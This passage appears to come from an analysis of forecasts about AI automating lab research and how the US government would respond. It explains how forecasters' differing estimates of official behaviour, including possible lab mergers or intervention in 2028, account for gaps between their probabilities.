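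The two agree about technology and about how Washington would treat less capable AI, so the whole nine-point gap comes from their different estimates of what officials would do in a situation no government has yet faced. By contrast, doubling the chance of level 5 in the mildest state, from 0.02 to 0.04, would add only 0.6 points.

A third forecaster could also reach 22.6% while agreeing with the first about politics. He would keep the chance of 0.30 but think it 68% likely that AI will do nearly all of the research, and split the remaining 32% between the other two states in the same proportions as before. News of faster AI progress should change the second forecaster's estimate more than his, because she expects a much stronger government reaction and is less sure that such AI is coming.

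Aschenbrenner's disagreement with Cheng and Katzke is also mainly about politics. They differ over whether officials would merge the labs once they believed superintelligence was close. Both forecasts fit the fact that the labs were still separate companies in December 2026, since neither required a merger so soon. A better test would be what officials do after they accept that AI is doing most of a lab's research.

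Intervention can change which state the world reaches, which complicates FutureSearch's approach. If officials stop labs from automating their research in 2028, the most capable state becomes less likely, and so does the takeover it might have provoked. A forecaster could lower the odds of that state because government will intervene, then conclude from the lower odds that it probably won't. Forecasters therefore have to be careful about which interventions each number already includes.
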